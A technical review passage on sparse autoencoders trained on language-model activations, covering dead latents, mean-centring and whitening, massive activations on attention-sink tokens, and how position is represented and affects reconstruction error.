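Dead latents raise the error indirectly, by leaving a smaller working dictionary. When Gao and colleagues did nothing to prevent this, up to 90% of latents died and the error rose substantially. Their scaling law for GPT-4 gives a rough estimate of the effect, assuming the remaining latents do as well as a smaller dictionary trained on its own. At k = 32, losing half of 131,000 latents would raise the error from 0.42 to about 0.45, and losing 90% would raise it to about 0.52. These increases are modest for such large losses because error falls slowly with dictionary size.

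Simon and colleagues report a direct comparison of reconstruction error only for artificial data, where centring lowered the error by a factor of ten at γ = 40. For real activations, they measured what the surviving latents represent. On ESM3, a centred autoencoder with 2,048 latents captured 100 of 187 biological concepts, while an uncentred one with 8,192 captured 73. This is good evidence that centring restored useful capacity, but it doesn't show how much centring reduced the reconstruction error.

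The same study gives little reason to blame the offset in language models. Autoencoders on some layers started with many dead latents, up to 33% in GPT-2 and 68% in ModernBERT, and centring brought both figures to zero. But Simon and colleagues could train autoencoders without dead latents on every language model they tried, so the offset caused no lasting loss of capacity in those models. They tested only small language models (GPT-2, two Pythia models and two versions of ModernBERT), and none from the Llama, Gemma or Qwen families.

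An offset could also add error directly if the autoencoder reconstructs it imprecisely. If the reconstructed offset's length is wrong by a fraction ε, the squared error rises by ε²‖μ‖² on every token. Dividing by the total variance, ‖σ‖², gives an FVU increase of ε²γ², where γ is computed from the unmodified activations. At γ = 15, a 1% error in length adds 0.02 to the FVU and a 3% error adds 0.20. At γ = 1, a 3% error adds less than 0.001. Shrinkage from an L1 penalty would make this error systematic wherever latents supply the offset. The decoder bias can cancel a constant shortfall, but only after training has moved it far enough.

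Large errors remain even in autoencoders that start with the offset removed. Gao and colleagues initialised the bias to the geometric median of the activations, so the constant in their scaling law did not depend on learning the bias from zero. Delisle and Tan subtracted the mean before training all their autoencoders, and the standard versions still left 12–33% of the variance outside the first principal component unexplained. These results show that an unlearned offset cannot be the main source of error in these models, but they don't measure the effect of centring, because neither group trained an uncentred version for comparison.

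### Always-active latents as artefacts

The offset also affects what a latent's density means, because a latent that starts with a large positive shift fires on every token, whatever the text contains. If the bias has not learned the mean, some latents have to supply it. In one layer each of AlphaFold3, ESM3 and the image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5, the bias had covered less than 0.3% of the mean after 100,000 steps, so latents had to supply nearly all of the offset in the reconstruction.

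Such latents are artefacts of initialisation. An almost constant value carries no information about the current token, and the decoder bias could supply it instead. A single latent pointing along μ could also represent the offset, using one of the 64 slots, or 1.6%. But at the start of TopK training, the k latents most closely aligned with μ fill all the slots on nearly every token, and nothing in the loss requires just one of them to represent the offset.

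A simple way to test whether the offset caused a dense latent is to retrain with the bias set to the geometric median. If no similar latent appears, the offset probably caused the original. If one does appear, it may track something that varies from token to token, which a constant cannot explain. For a model such as GPT-2, where γ is below 1 in the layer that Simon and colleagues show, the formulas predict practically no always-active latents at the start of training, so the offset is unlikely to explain dense latents there.

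### What each preprocessing step removes

Developers also rescale activations before training, and it is easy to confuse the effects of the different steps:

| Step | What it removes | What decoding has to add back |
|---|---|---|
| Subtract the mean or geometric median | The offset | A fixed vector |
| Divide everything by one number | Only the overall scale | A fixed factor |
| Normalise each token | Differences in length between tokens | One or two numbers for every token |
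| Whiten | The offset, correlations and differences in variance | A fixed vector and matrix |

Fixed quantities are easy to restore. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026), a study of how autoencoders differ between training runs, folds the mean and standard deviation of the activations into the weights after training, so inputs and outputs need no separate rescaling. Dividing by one number doesn't change γ, so it doesn't change the initial share of dead latents either. It does make ‖μ‖ smaller in absolute terms, which might speed up recovery, judging by the comparison of AlphaFold3 with ESM3.

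Normalising each token is different because it divides out a length that varies from token to token, and that length is lost unless the autoencoder stores it separately. Gao and colleagues also subtract "the mean over the d_model dimension", which is the average of one token's own coordinates, not the mean activation μ. Subtracting this single number leaves a large outlier dimension almost unchanged. Normalisation cannot replace centring either. On ESM3 it lowered the share of dead latents to about 20%, but the autoencoder recovered fewer concepts than one without any preprocessing, and on artificial data it failed to solve the problem.

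Delisle and Tan compared several of these steps on four language models, undoing each step before measuring the error. Their standard autoencoder was already mean-centred, so the comparison isolates what the other steps add. Scaling each token to length 1 raised the FVU by about 1% or less in GPT-2 and Pythia-1.4B. Also subtracting the average of each token's coordinates slightly reduced the error in Gemma 2 2B, but in Qwen-2.5-7B it raised the unexplained share of the variance outside the first principal component from 32% to 47%.

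Normalisation changes the FVU unless it is undone before measuring. For one of OpenAI's GPT-2 dictionaries, the error outside the first principal component was 10.9 times the total FVU on the original activations and 1.03 times on the normalised ones. FVU figures from autoencoders with different preprocessing are therefore not directly comparable.

### Tests of whitening

Whitening goes furthest, since it gives every direction the same variance. *Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning* (Sarawatula and Klindt, 2025) tested it on Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B with ReLU and TopK autoencoders. With whitening, average explained variance fell from 81.3% to 77.2% for ReLU and from 83.7% to 79.4% for TopK, so the unexplained part grew by roughly a quarter. Replacing the model's activations with reconstructions also degraded its predictions slightly more with whitening than without.

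Single latents nevertheless became better at classifying text, with accuracy rising from about 76% to 81% for both designs. ReLU autoencoders also improved on two tests of how cleanly latents separate concepts, while TopK autoencoders showed no significant change on either. Whitening includes mean subtraction, and Sarawatula and Klindt compared it only with standard training, so their results cannot separate the effect of mean subtraction from that of the rest of whitening.

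They measured the training loss after undoing the whitening, so the autoencoder still minimised ordinary squared error. The autoencoder may have done worse because the sparsity constraint applied to the whitened values. A latent can have a large whitened value but contribute little once its direction shrinks back to its original scale. Sarawatula and Klindt suggest, as a related cause, that treating all directions equally uses part of the budget on noise.

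Delisle and Tan compared centring plus whitening with centring alone. Adding whitening raised the total FVU in all four models, by 5–13% in three and to 2.4 times the centring-only value in Qwen-2.5-7B. Outside the first principal component, the error fell by 39% in Qwen but changed by less than 2% in GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B and Gemma 2 2B. When reconstructions replaced the original activations, whitening lowered the next-token loss from 2.505 to 2.465 in Qwen, made almost no difference in Gemma and raised the loss slightly in GPT-2 and Pythia.

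## Massive activations on attention-sink tokens

Subtracting the mean does little to remove massive activations, because they appear on only a few tokens in each text. An SAE needs little capacity to represent them, since they are almost the same every time. But they are so large that one token can account for half or more of the total squared norm of a text's activations, which gives that token a strong influence on training and on the reported error.

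### Where massive activations appear

*Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) defines a massive activation as a value whose magnitude is above 100 and at least roughly 1,000 times the median magnitude in its layer. In a middle layer of Meta's LLaMA2-7B, a short sentence produces about 40,000 values, at most four of them massive. Their magnitudes were 2,622, 1,547, 802 and 477, against a median of 0.2. All four were in coordinates 1415 and 2533, on the first token and on the first full stop or line break. Texts with neither a full stop nor a line break had only two massive activations, both on the first token.

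The affected tokens differ between models. In LLaMA2-13B and GPT-2, only the first token has massive activations. In LLaMA2-70B, Mistral-7B and Phi-2, they also occur on delimiters and on words with little meaning of their own, such as "and" or "of". The coordinates also differ between models but are always the same within one model. In LLaMA2-7B and 13B, none of these coordinates were among the outlier dimensions that Sun, Chen and colleagues found using the definition from *LLM.int8()*.

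Whether the first token produces a spike depends far more on its position than on which word it is. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, tried every vocabulary item at the start of a text in seven Llama and Qwen models. In each model, at least 98% of the items produced a spike in first position, but they rarely produced one later in the text. Mistral-7B is an exception. Oh, Shin and Oh (2024), in *House of Cards*, found that its first token spikes only if it is BOS, the special token that marks the beginning of a sequence. Without BOS, the spike appears on the first full stop.

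Massive activations appear and disappear abruptly from one layer to the next. In LLaMA2-7B, which has 32 layers, they first appear in the output of layer 2 and stay nearly constant until layer 30. They also vary little between texts. Over 100 texts, the largest activation by magnitude averaged 2,557 in LLaMA2-7B, with a standard deviation of 141, and −1,278 in LLaMA2-13B, with a standard deviation of 15.

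### From a feed-forward block to an attention sink

Each layer has an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward block, which processes every token separately. Oh and colleagues traced the spike in Llama-3-8B to the feed-forward block of layer 2. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found the same pattern in other Llama and Qwen models, where one or two early feed-forward blocks write the spike into the residual stream. The spike persists through the middle of the network because the blocks there add values to its coordinates that are typically 100 to 1,000 times smaller. Near the end, one or more blocks cancel it by writing values of similar size and opposite sign.

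An attention head outputs a weighted average of information from the current token and the tokens before it. The first token has none before it, so all the weight falls on the token itself, and the attention block applies the same linear map to it in every text. According to Sun, Canziani and colleagues, this map pushes the token towards a direction that strongly activates the feed-forward block. Full stops and line breaks move towards that direction in a similar way, because they attend mostly to themselves in early attention heads.

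The feed-forward block in these models computes pairs of linear readings of its input, passes one reading of each pair through a function called SiLU, and multiplies the two. SiLU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns large negative ones into nearly zero. If it changes little, the output in a spike coordinate is roughly

λ(s·h)²

where h is the normalised input, s is the direction that triggers the spike and λ is a very large number. Doubling the alignment with s quadruples the output. In Llama 2 7B, all the spike coordinates have nearly the same s, which explains why they spike together and in almost fixed proportions.

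Before the next block reads the token, the model normalises it:

RMSNorm(x) = √d · x / ‖x‖

where d is the number of coordinates. (Learned weights then rescale each coordinate.) LLaMA2-13B has 5,120 coordinates, and its first token has values of about −1,278 and −788 in two of them. These alone give the vector a length of about 1,500, so normalisation turns them into about −61 and −38 in every text. A coordinate with a typical magnitude of 0.4 becomes 0.02. On an ordinary token, whose length would be about 42 if its coordinates were normally distributed, the same 0.4 would become about 0.7. The first token's own content is still there, but it reaches the next block about 35 times weaker than usual.

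Attention heads then use this nearly constant vector. A head computes a query from the current token and a key from each token it can attend to, and gives the most weight to the keys that best match the query. The spike token's key is almost the same in every text. In some heads, the queries of ordinary tokens lie closer to this key than to the keys of other ordinary tokens, so the spike token receives most of the attention and becomes an attention sink. Because a head's attention weights must add up to 1, the sink takes up weight that isn't useful on other tokens. Sun, Chen and colleagues found that attention in LLaMA2-7B concentrates on the spike tokens from layer 3 onwards, immediately after the spikes appear.

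A model can also develop sinks without large spikes. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained several Llama-style models with 7 billion parameters from scratch, changing only how they normalise activations:

| Normalisation | Largest activation | Sink ratio | Perplexity (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before each block (standard) | 3,818 | 46.0% | 10.1 |
| Before and after each block | 520 | 44.7% | 9.8 |
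| After each block, and on queries and keys | 92 | 42.0% | 10.0 |
| Replaced by a bounded function of each coordinate | 153 | 61.0% | 10.0 |

Normalising a block's output limits how much it can add to the residual stream. This shrinks massive activations by a factor of seven or more but only slightly lowers the sink ratio, which measures how common attention sinks are. Gemma 2 normalises at both the start and the end of each block, as Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) note in *Gemma Scope*, so its massive activations may cause fewer problems for SAEs than those in Llama or Qwen models.

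### Competing explanations from 2026

Shi, Wang and colleagues argued in *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (May 2026) that massive activations always emerge in a single layer. For Qwen2.5 7B, this conflicts with the March 2026 paper by Sun, Canziani and colleagues, which lists the feed-forward blocks of two consecutive layers as sources of the spike.

The May paper reports that the normalisation just before the feed-forward block also contributes to the spike. In Qwen3-4B, the spike arises in layer 7. The normalisation's learned weights there are especially large in the coordinates where the first token's activation is concentrated, so this token enters the feed-forward block with a much larger vector than the others. Shi, Wang and colleagues still consider the feed-forward block the main cause and think the normalisation controls the spike's size.

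In *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, Mao, Chen and colleagues (October 2026) narrowed the trigger for massive activations down to one coordinate of the feed-forward block's input, which is coordinate 894 in LLaMA-3.2-1B. In an example text, this coordinate was 8.8 on the first token and between −0.8 and 1.0 on the others. All other coordinates on the first token were below 2 in magnitude. They then fed random vectors into the block. Moving a vector's largest value into coordinate 894 produced massive activations in the output, but moving it into either of two other coordinates did not.

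Mao and colleagues also questioned the March paper's assumption that SiLU barely changes its input on spike tokens. If SiLU changed nothing, the cosine similarity and length ratio between the values before and after it would both be 1. They were 0.97 and 0.81 in LLaMA-2-7B, but 0.23 and 0.16 in Qwen2.5-1.5B. The researchers judged that only LLaMA-2-7B, out of six models, roughly satisfied the assumption.

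This objection limits the scope of the March derivation more than it refutes the explanation. Sun, Canziani and colleagues derived the formula for Llama 2 7B and said that other models differ in the details. The October derivation doesn't need the assumption, because SiLU can remove the negative readings while the positive ones still multiply in pairs. It also gives an output that grows with the square of the input. The two papers would agree fully in any model where the trigger direction s points mostly along one coordinate.

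In another October experiment, Mao and colleagues overwrote coordinate 894 on the first token and measured the average share of attention that the token received in the next layer. The share stayed at about 0.89 for every value down to −2.5, and fell to 0.46 only at −7.5 and below. A value typical of ordinary tokens therefore didn't weaken the sink. A large value in this coordinate can trigger a spike in random vectors, but the sink on real first tokens doesn't seem to depend on a large value there.

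These papers agree that an early feed-forward block creates the spike, that the resulting vector is almost the same in every text, and that it persists through most of the network. An SAE trained on any of the middle layers will therefore have this vector among its inputs.

### Sinks and the output layer

Some directions in the final activation barely affect the predictions that the output layer computes from it. Cancedda (2024) linked attention sinks to such directions. According to Shi, Wang and colleagues' summary of this work, the beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token writes to a "dark subspace" of the residual stream and remains stable across layers.

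An SAE error in these directions would have little direct effect on predictions because the output layer is nearly insensitive to them. But it could have a large indirect effect by changing which tokens later attention heads attend to.

### What an SAE does with a spike

Suppose the first token of every text has an activation v + c, where v is the constant spike and c is the token's own content. One latent with a decoder vector along v can reconstruct the spike. In texts of 1,024 tokens, it would fire on about 0.1% of tokens and add 0.001 to L0. A massive activation is therefore a sparse feature, which a latent can represent under the sparsity constraint. The latent can also match small differences in the spike's size between texts by taking a larger or smaller value, because the spike coordinates keep nearly the same proportions.

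An SAE can have a very small relative error on this token and still reconstruct none of its content. If v has a length of 3,000 and c has a length of 100, the content makes up about 0.1% of the token's squared length, so an SAE that reconstructs v perfectly and omits c would still explain 99.9% of it.

Spikes can also reduce the number of latents active on other tokens during training. The risk is greatest with BatchTopK, a variant of TopK that keeps the largest latent values across a whole batch instead of k values on each token. For example, suppose a batch has 1,024 tokens, and the first token's activation vector has length 3,000 while the others have length 100. With an average of 50 active latents per token, BatchTopK keeps 51,200 values across the batch. If the activation vectors have 4,096 coordinates and the autoencoder has 65,536 latents with random encoder vectors, the spike token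 would take about 29,800 of those values, leaving about 21 for each of the other tokens. This calculation applies only to the start of training, because training can correct the imbalance once one latent has learned the spike.

*Size Doesn't Matter* (2026) compares a standard BatchTopK SAE with one whose encoder scores each latent by cosine similarity, so that the length of the activation has no influence. Only 13.4% of the standard SAE's 64,450 working latents mainly represented a direction. The others responded mainly to the length of the activation, and 86% of their nonzero values were on the quarter of tokens with the longest activations. The two SAEs explained about the same share of variance, but the cosine-scored one did 14.6% better on tests that classify text from a few latents.

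This is evidence that differences in length can waste much of a dictionary without showing up in the reconstruction score. But a quarter of all tokens is a far larger group than the attention sinks, so the result concerns long activations in general and doesn't show how much of the waste comes from massive activations.

### How one token can hide error or create it

To see how one token can affect the reported error, suppose a text has 1,024 tokens and the mean activation is zero. The first token's activation has length 3,000, and the others have length 100. The first token's squared length is 9 million, and the squared lengths of the other 1,023 sum to 10.23 million, so the first token accounts for 47% of the total squared length.

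Suppose an SAE leaves 20% of the squared length unexplained on every ordinary token. If its training data included first tokens, it may leave only 0.1% of the first token's squared length unexplained. The total squared error is then 9,000 from the first token plus 2,046,000 from the ordinary tokens, and dividing by 19.23 million gives an FVU of about 11%. If its training data excluded first tokens, it might leave 50% of the first token's squared length unexplained. The total is then 4,500,000 + 2,046,000, which gives an FVU of about 34%.

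| First token in the evaluation | Pooled FVU | Average of the separate token errors |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstructed to 0.1% error | 10.7% | 20.0% |
| Reconstructed to 50% error | 34.0% | 20.0% |
| Left out | 20.0% | 20.0% |

The SAE reconstructs ordinary tokens equally well in all three rows. In the first row, the spike lowers the reported error to just over half of the error on those tokens, and in the second it adds error that doesn't come from them. Averaging each token's relative error gives about 20% in every row, because the first token then has a weight of only 1/1,024.

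The lengths in this example are realistic for some models. In LLaMA2-13B, the first token has a length of about 1,500. If the coordinates of the other tokens are roughly normally distributed, their median magnitude of 0.4 implies a length of a little over 40 per token, so the first token accounts for about half of the total squared length in a text of 1,024 tokens. By the same estimate, the four massive activations in LLaMA2-7B account for about 96% of the total. With the error on ordinary tokens still at 20%, pooled FVU would then be about 1% if the SAE reconstructed the massive activations well, and close to 50% if it left half of their squared length unexplained.

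The first token's share of the total squared length also depends on how long the text is. With the invented activation lengths of 3,000 and 100, its share is 88% in a text of 128 tokens but only 10% in one of 8,192. Two evaluations of the same SAE can therefore give different FVUs just because one used shorter texts.

Delisle and Tan found a near-perfect score for Qwen-2.5-7B, which resembles the first row of the table but is much more extreme. However, they separated the error by direction, not by token. No published study appears to have measured the same SAE's error with and without sink tokens, which would be a simple way to find out how much the spikes distort reported scores.

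### What released SAEs leave out

Several groups that publish SAEs avoid the problem by excluding special tokens. For Gemma Scope, a collection of JumpReLU SAEs for Gemma 2, Lieberum and colleagues collected activations from texts of 1,024 tokens and discarded those on BOS, end-of-sequence and padding tokens. They then divided all activations by a constant so that their average squared length was 1.

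With this kind of scaling, including spikes would have changed the effective sparsity penalty. In the invented example, the average squared length is 10,000 for ordinary activations but about 18,800 over all tokens. Scaling by the larger figure would reduce the average squared length of ordinary activations from 1 to 0.53, so the same λ would carry nearly twice as much weight relative to their reconstruction error. Developers could lower λ to compensate, but a value chosen for one model or layer would be less likely to suit another with different spikes.

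*Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) covers the Gemma 3 models and keeps most of the earlier training procedure. It also masks padding, start and end tokens when calculating reconstruction error, next-token loss and latent densities, so these figures describe ordinary tokens if no other tokens had massive activations.

He, Shu and colleagues (2024) trained the 256 SAEs in *Llama Scope* on activations from Llama-3.1-8B. They put a begin-of-text token before every document and excluded it and the end-of-text token from training. They describe scaling inputs to a length of √d, but their formula divides by the average length over all tokens. This preserves relative differences in length between tokens, so an activation vector with a spike would remain much longer than the others.

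He et al. evaluated the SAEs on 50 million tokens of held-out text, but they don't specify in the main text whether they included the special tokens. Their measure of explained variance also divides the error by the squared length of the activation without subtracting the mean, so reconstructing the offset raises the score. Both issues make their scores hard to compare with those for Gemma.

Practice for GPT-2 small is less uniform. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) lists detailed settings for SAEs trained on a billion tokens but does not mention excluding the first token. The paper describes scaling activations to a length of √768. If each token is scaled separately, as in Gao and colleagues' SAEs, the first token has no more weight in the loss than any other.

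Excluding only special tokens would leave some sink tokens in the data. In LLaMA2-7B, the first full stop or line break also has massive activations. Qwen3-4B has no start token, as Shi, Wang and colleagues point out, so its spike falls on whatever ordinary token comes first. Excluding activations by length would work better. For example, a limit of ten times the median length would remove the spike in the invented case and keep every other token.

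Excluding sink tokens from SAE training probably loses little information about the text, because normalisation suppresses most of their own content before later blocks process them. However, the SAE then cannot reliably reconstruct them.

### Inserting an SAE trained without sink tokens

This becomes a problem when researchers replace the model's activations with reconstructions to measure how SAE error affects its predictions. If the SAE reconstructs the first token's activation poorly, the error may affect every later token that attends to it. No study seems to have tested this directly, but researchers have removed massive activations in other ways.

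Sun, Chen and colleagues changed the massive activations in the layer where they first appear and left everything else intact. Setting them to zero in LLaMA2-13B raised perplexity on the WikiText data set from 4.88 to 5,729. In LLaMA2-7B, perplexity became infinite, and average accuracy on five multiple-choice and yes-or-no tests fell from 69% to 37%. Setting the same number of typical values to zero had no effect. Replacing the massive activations with their averages over 100 texts didn't change perplexity on WikiText in either model, so constants can replace them.

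Removing the source of the massive activations also makes the model much worse at predicting text. In Llama-3-8B, Oh and colleagues zeroed the weights that produce the five largest values inside the feed-forward block where the massive activations form. These weights make up about 0.0005% of the model's parameters, but zeroing them raised average perplexity on three data sets from 8.2 to 122.7.

An SAE trained without sink tokens may overshoot the spike rather than set it to zero, depending on its activation function. Suppose a JumpReLU SAE has 65,536 latents for activations with 4,096 coordinates. Each latent's encoder vector equals its decoder vector, and these vectors are randomly oriented relative to the spike. If the SAE's fixed thresholds suit activations of length 100 and the spike is 30 times as long, nearly half of the latents would fire. Together they would produce a vector about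 eight times as long as the spike, with a cosine similarity of 0.94 to it.

A TopK SAE with k = 50 would have the opposite problem, because its 50 latents could supply only about 15% of the spike. The reconstruction would have a cosine similarity of 0.36 to the original. These numbers assume random encoder vectors, which real ones are not, so they are only a rough guide to the kind of failure to expect.

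The JumpReLU failure might do less harm to later tokens than its size suggests. The next block normalises the vector, which removes the excess length, so the sink's key would stay close to its usual value. But the blocks that cancel the spike near the end of the network would probably write only their usual amount, so most of the oversized vector would remain and spoil the prediction at the first token. The TopK reconstruction has the wrong direction, which normalisation cannot correct. The sink's key would change, and heads that normally attend to the sink could attend to ordinary tokens instead, mixing unneeded information into every later activation.

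Researchers can avoid both failures by leaving the original activation in place on sink tokens. The results of Sun, Chen and colleagues suggest that adding back a stored average should also work, although they replaced only the massive values and kept the token's other coordinates. Either way, the measured rise in next-token loss reflects errors on the tokens the SAE was trained on.

Masking special tokens when averaging the results removes their losses from the average, but if the SAE has also replaced their activations, the damage to later tokens still affects the score. McDougall and colleagues describe masking special tokens when they aggregate their metrics, which leaves unclear whether the model received the original activations or the reconstructions at those positions. If a model relies on a large activation spike, this difference could determine whether an SAE appears to preserve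 the model's predictions or destroy them.

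## Position signals

Massive activations occur on only a few tokens, but every token has a position, and a model needs that information throughout the text. Word order would have little effect on attention's output if position affected neither the attention weights nor the vectors being averaged. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) point out in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* that a model also has to track how far it is into a sentence to predict the full stop. They suggest that models may therefore store position in a consistent direction in every activation, which an SAE then learns.

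### How position gets into the activation

GPT-2 has a table of learned vectors, one for each position in the text. In *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, Wang (2026) writes the activation at position t as an exact sum:

x(t) = token embedding + p(t) + outputs of all earlier attention heads and feed-forward blocks

where p(t) is the vector for position t. Neighbouring positions have very similar vectors, so p(t) moves along a smooth curve as t increases. Yedidia found in 2023 that this curve is a helix, which needs only three of GPT-2 small's 768 dimensions.

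Most newer models use rotary embeddings instead, which add nothing to the residual stream. As *Rotary Offset Features in Large Language Models* (2025) describes, these embeddings pair up the coordinates of each query and key and rotate each pair by an angle that depends on the token's position. When a head compares a query with a key, the rotations make the result depend on how far apart the two tokens are, but not on where they are in the text.

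A rotary model can still compute absolute position through attention. Suppose a head attends equally to all tokens so far, and only the first token contributes a direction v to the average. The head's output at position t then contains v/t. The coefficient 1/t is 0.5 at the second token and 0.1 at the tenth, but it barely changes between the hundredth (0.0100) and the next (0.0099). This signal would therefore separate early positions much more than later ones.

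Delisle and Tan tested whether position is present in the middle layers of eight models. They fitted a linear map that predicts the logarithm of a token's position from its activation, using texts of up to 128 tokens. On new articles, the map explained 99% of the variance in log position in GPT-2 and 92–97% in seven rotary models. Some of this accuracy probably comes from the first token's spike. After they removed the first principal component, the figure fell to 74% in Llama-3.1-8B and 68% in Gemma 2 9B but stayed at 95% in Qwen-2.5-7B. These figures don't measure the size of the position signal, because a linear map can predict position accurately from a signal that makes up very little of the activation's variance.

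### Covering a curve with straight directions

A dictionary of sparsely active directions is poorly suited to representing a curve that every token's activation lies on. Suppose the activation moves once around a circle as position goes from the start of a text to the end. Four latents, two pointing in opposite directions along each axis of the circle, can reconstruct every point exactly, but two of them must be active on nearly every token.

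An SAE can halve that cost by spacing n decoder vectors evenly around the circle and using only the nearest one at each position. The share of the circle's variance that this leaves unexplained is

1/2 − (n/4π) · sin(2π/n)

which is close to 3.3/n² when n is large.

| Latents around the circle | Density of each latent | Variance left unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 25% | 18% |
| 8 | 13% | 5% |
| 16 | 6% | 1.3% |
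| 32 | 3% | 0.3% |

Limiting the number of active latents favours tiling, in which each latent covers a short stretch of the text. Tiling uses up dictionary entries, but an SAE has thousands of entries and only a few dozen active latents per token. With more than ten tiles, every latent has a density below 0.1, so a signal present on every token produces no dense latents.

In a ReLU autoencoder, the tiles must also overlap. A latent's value peaks in the middle of its range and falls to zero at the edges, so a neighbouring latent must already be active near the edges to keep the reconstruction from shrinking.

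### Position latents in layer 0 of GPT-2 small

Chughtai and Lau (2024) found this kind of tiling in *Understanding Positional Features in Layer 0 SAEs*, an informal study of one SAE with 24,576 latents. The SAE's input is the residual stream of GPT-2 small before the first layer, where each activation is the sum of a token embedding and a position vector. They could therefore generate every possible input by combining each token with each position, and could vary one while holding the other fixed.

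Each latent was scored for its response to position by averaging its value over all tokens at each position and taking the highest average. Only about 50 latents scored high, and together they covered all 128 positions in the SAE's training texts. Before the ReLU, each of these latents had a value that oscillated along the text but rose above zero in only one range, so the latent fired only there. If two of them were active at each position, their average density would be about 4%.

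Each of the first few positions had at least one latent of its own, while later positions shared latents. This makes sense because the position vectors are more spread out at the start of the text. Position latents and token latents were almost entirely separate. Chughtai and Lau don't expect this separation to hold in later layers, where attention mixes position with content.

The SAE's reconstruction error rose sharply on texts longer than 128 tokens, becoming much larger than the error of a random vector of similar norm. Position latents fired as if the token were much earlier in the text, and token latents fired on the wrong tokens. For example, a latent for arrows such as "->" also fired on the fragment "leep" late in a text. The SAE had not been trained on the later position vectors, so it could neither reconstruct them nor keep them from interfering with its other latents.

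This is the clearest evidence that position alone can cause SAE error, since activations before the first layer contain no context. But it concerns positions outside the training range, so it doesn't show how much error the 50 latents leave within the first 128 tokens. The calculation for a circle suggests this error could be small. Chughtai and Lau thought a little more training on longer texts might fix the problem. They noted that SAEs trained on Pythia, which uses rotary embeddings, don't seem to have it.

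### Position in the later layers of GPT-2 small

A forum post, *SAE Training Dataset Influence in Feature Matching*, looked for position signals in all 12 layers of GPT-2 small. It plots the average latent value at each token position for a set of TopK autoencoders. The average rises and falls twice along the text in most layers, and four times in layers 1 to 3. Rising and falling twice would fit a helix that makes about two turns.

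The post speculates that the doubling occurs because position latents form a separate group in the early layers. Antipodal pairs could also produce it. If a direction's coefficient follows a wave, the activations of the two latents in a pair add up to the coefficient's absolute value, which peaks twice in each cycle. The post doesn't test either explanation.

The post tested whether position embeddings cause the pattern by setting them to zero in one test and shuffling them in another. The pattern disappeared both times. But both changes also made GPT-2's predictions worse and increased the SAE error, so the autoencoders were receiving activations unlike those in their training data. The pattern may have disappeared because the position signal was gone or because the activations had changed in other ways. The autoencoders were also trained on sequences of 128 tokens, while the shuffling covered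 1,024 positions. In Chughtai and Lau's study, position latents broke down beyond 128 tokens, so some of the pattern could be an artefact of the short training sequences.

### Position latents in Gemma 2 2B

Sun, Stolfo and colleagues searched for position latents among the dense latents of the Gemma Scope autoencoders for Gemma 2 2B, a model with rotary position embeddings. They ran the model on 5,000 contexts of 1,024 tokens and projected each activation onto the decoder vector of each dense latent. They then calculated the rank correlation between this projection and the token's distance from the start of the context, from the last newline and from the last full stop. They counted a latent as tracking position if any of these correlations was above 0.4 or below −0.4.

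Sun, Stolfo and colleagues used projections instead of the latents' values because they suspected that a direction encodes position even when the latent is below its threshold. Rank correlation compares only the order of the values, so it can detect a signal that flattens later in the text as well as one that grows steadily.

Latents that track position within a sentence or paragraph were common before layer 10 of the model's 26 layers. Latents that track distance from the start of the context appeared in layers throughout the model. The paragraph latents ignored newlines added only for formatting, which suggests that they track real paragraph breaks. Full stops and newlines tend to occur together, so many latents correlated with position in both the sentence and the paragraph.

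The 0.4 threshold is fairly low, since at that value position accounts for only 16% of the variation in rank, and a latent just above it may mostly track something else. The method would also miss most of the latents that Chughtai and Lau found, because a latent that covers a short stretch of text isn't dense, and one that peaks halfway through the context has a rank correlation near zero. The search can find directions along which the activation keeps rising or falling with position, but it cannot rule out that Gemma's autoencoders also cover a curve with many latents, each active over a short stretch.

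### Reconstruction error along the text

If autoencoders represent position badly, their error may depend on where a token is. Lieberum and colleagues plotted the squared error at each position for Gemma Scope autoencoders with 131,000 latents in the middle layer of Gemma 2 9B. The texts had 1,024 tokens, and the plots leave out special tokens. On a scale running to about 0.4, the error started close to zero and rose quickly over the first few tokens. What happened next depended on which part of the model the SAE reconstructed:

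| Input to the SAE | Error after the first few tokens |
|---|---|
| Residual stream | Keeps rising and levels off gradually |
| Attention output | Keeps rising, but is almost flat after 100 tokens |
| Feed-forward output | Peaks at around the tenth token, then declines slightly |

Other layers, dictionary sizes and sparsity settings gave similar curves, as did Gemma 2 2B. The reconstructions also seemed to affect next-token loss slightly less for the first few tokens, but those measurements were noisy.

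Gao and colleagues found that later tokens are harder to reconstruct, so average error depends on the length of the evaluation texts. The first 100 tokens make up 78% of a 128-token text but only 10% of a 1,024-token one, so the same SAE would probably have a lower average error on the shorter texts.

### Three possible causes

The error could rise along the text because the position signal is badly represented, since early positions have their own latents while later ones share them. However, the later position vectors are also more alike, so sharing a latent loses less accuracy there, and it isn't clear that dividing positions among latents this way would be enough to cause the rise.

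Gao and colleagues suggested instead that the error rises because activations later in the text contain more features. A count of possible texts supports this. Gemma 2 has a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens, so the first token after the start token can produce at most 256,000 different activations. An SAE with 131,000 latents could give many of the common ones a latent each. At the next token, there are about 65 billion possible two-token texts. Given this growth, one would expect the error to start near zero and rise steeply.

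The error curve for feed-forward outputs fits this account less well because it peaks around the tenth token. Lieberum and colleagues speculate that feed-forward blocks mostly do local work, such as detecting short phrases, and need little context. Attention is more useful when there is a lot of earlier text.

Early tokens may also be easier to reconstruct because they are unusual in other ways. Gao and colleagues found that the first token, which has a huge norm in GPT-2 small, had a very low normalised error, but replacing its activation with the reconstruction hurt the prediction at that position much more than at others. The first token's large norm cannot explain the results for Gemma Scope, which exclude the start token. Other early tokens could still differ from later ones, for example because they have little to attend to except the start token. Rarity alone should make the SAE reconstruct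 early tokens worse, since the first ten positions supply only about 1% of the training data in texts of 1,024 tokens.

None of these studies separates the three causes within the range of positions that the SAE saw in training. In GPT-2, a study could do this by starting a short text at position 500 instead of position 1, so that the tokens had late position vectors but little context. If their error were as low as it usually is at the start of a text, position vectors could not be causing the rise in error. This test would not work in a rotary model, because rotary attention depends on the differences between positions, and shifting all the positions equally leaves those unchanged.

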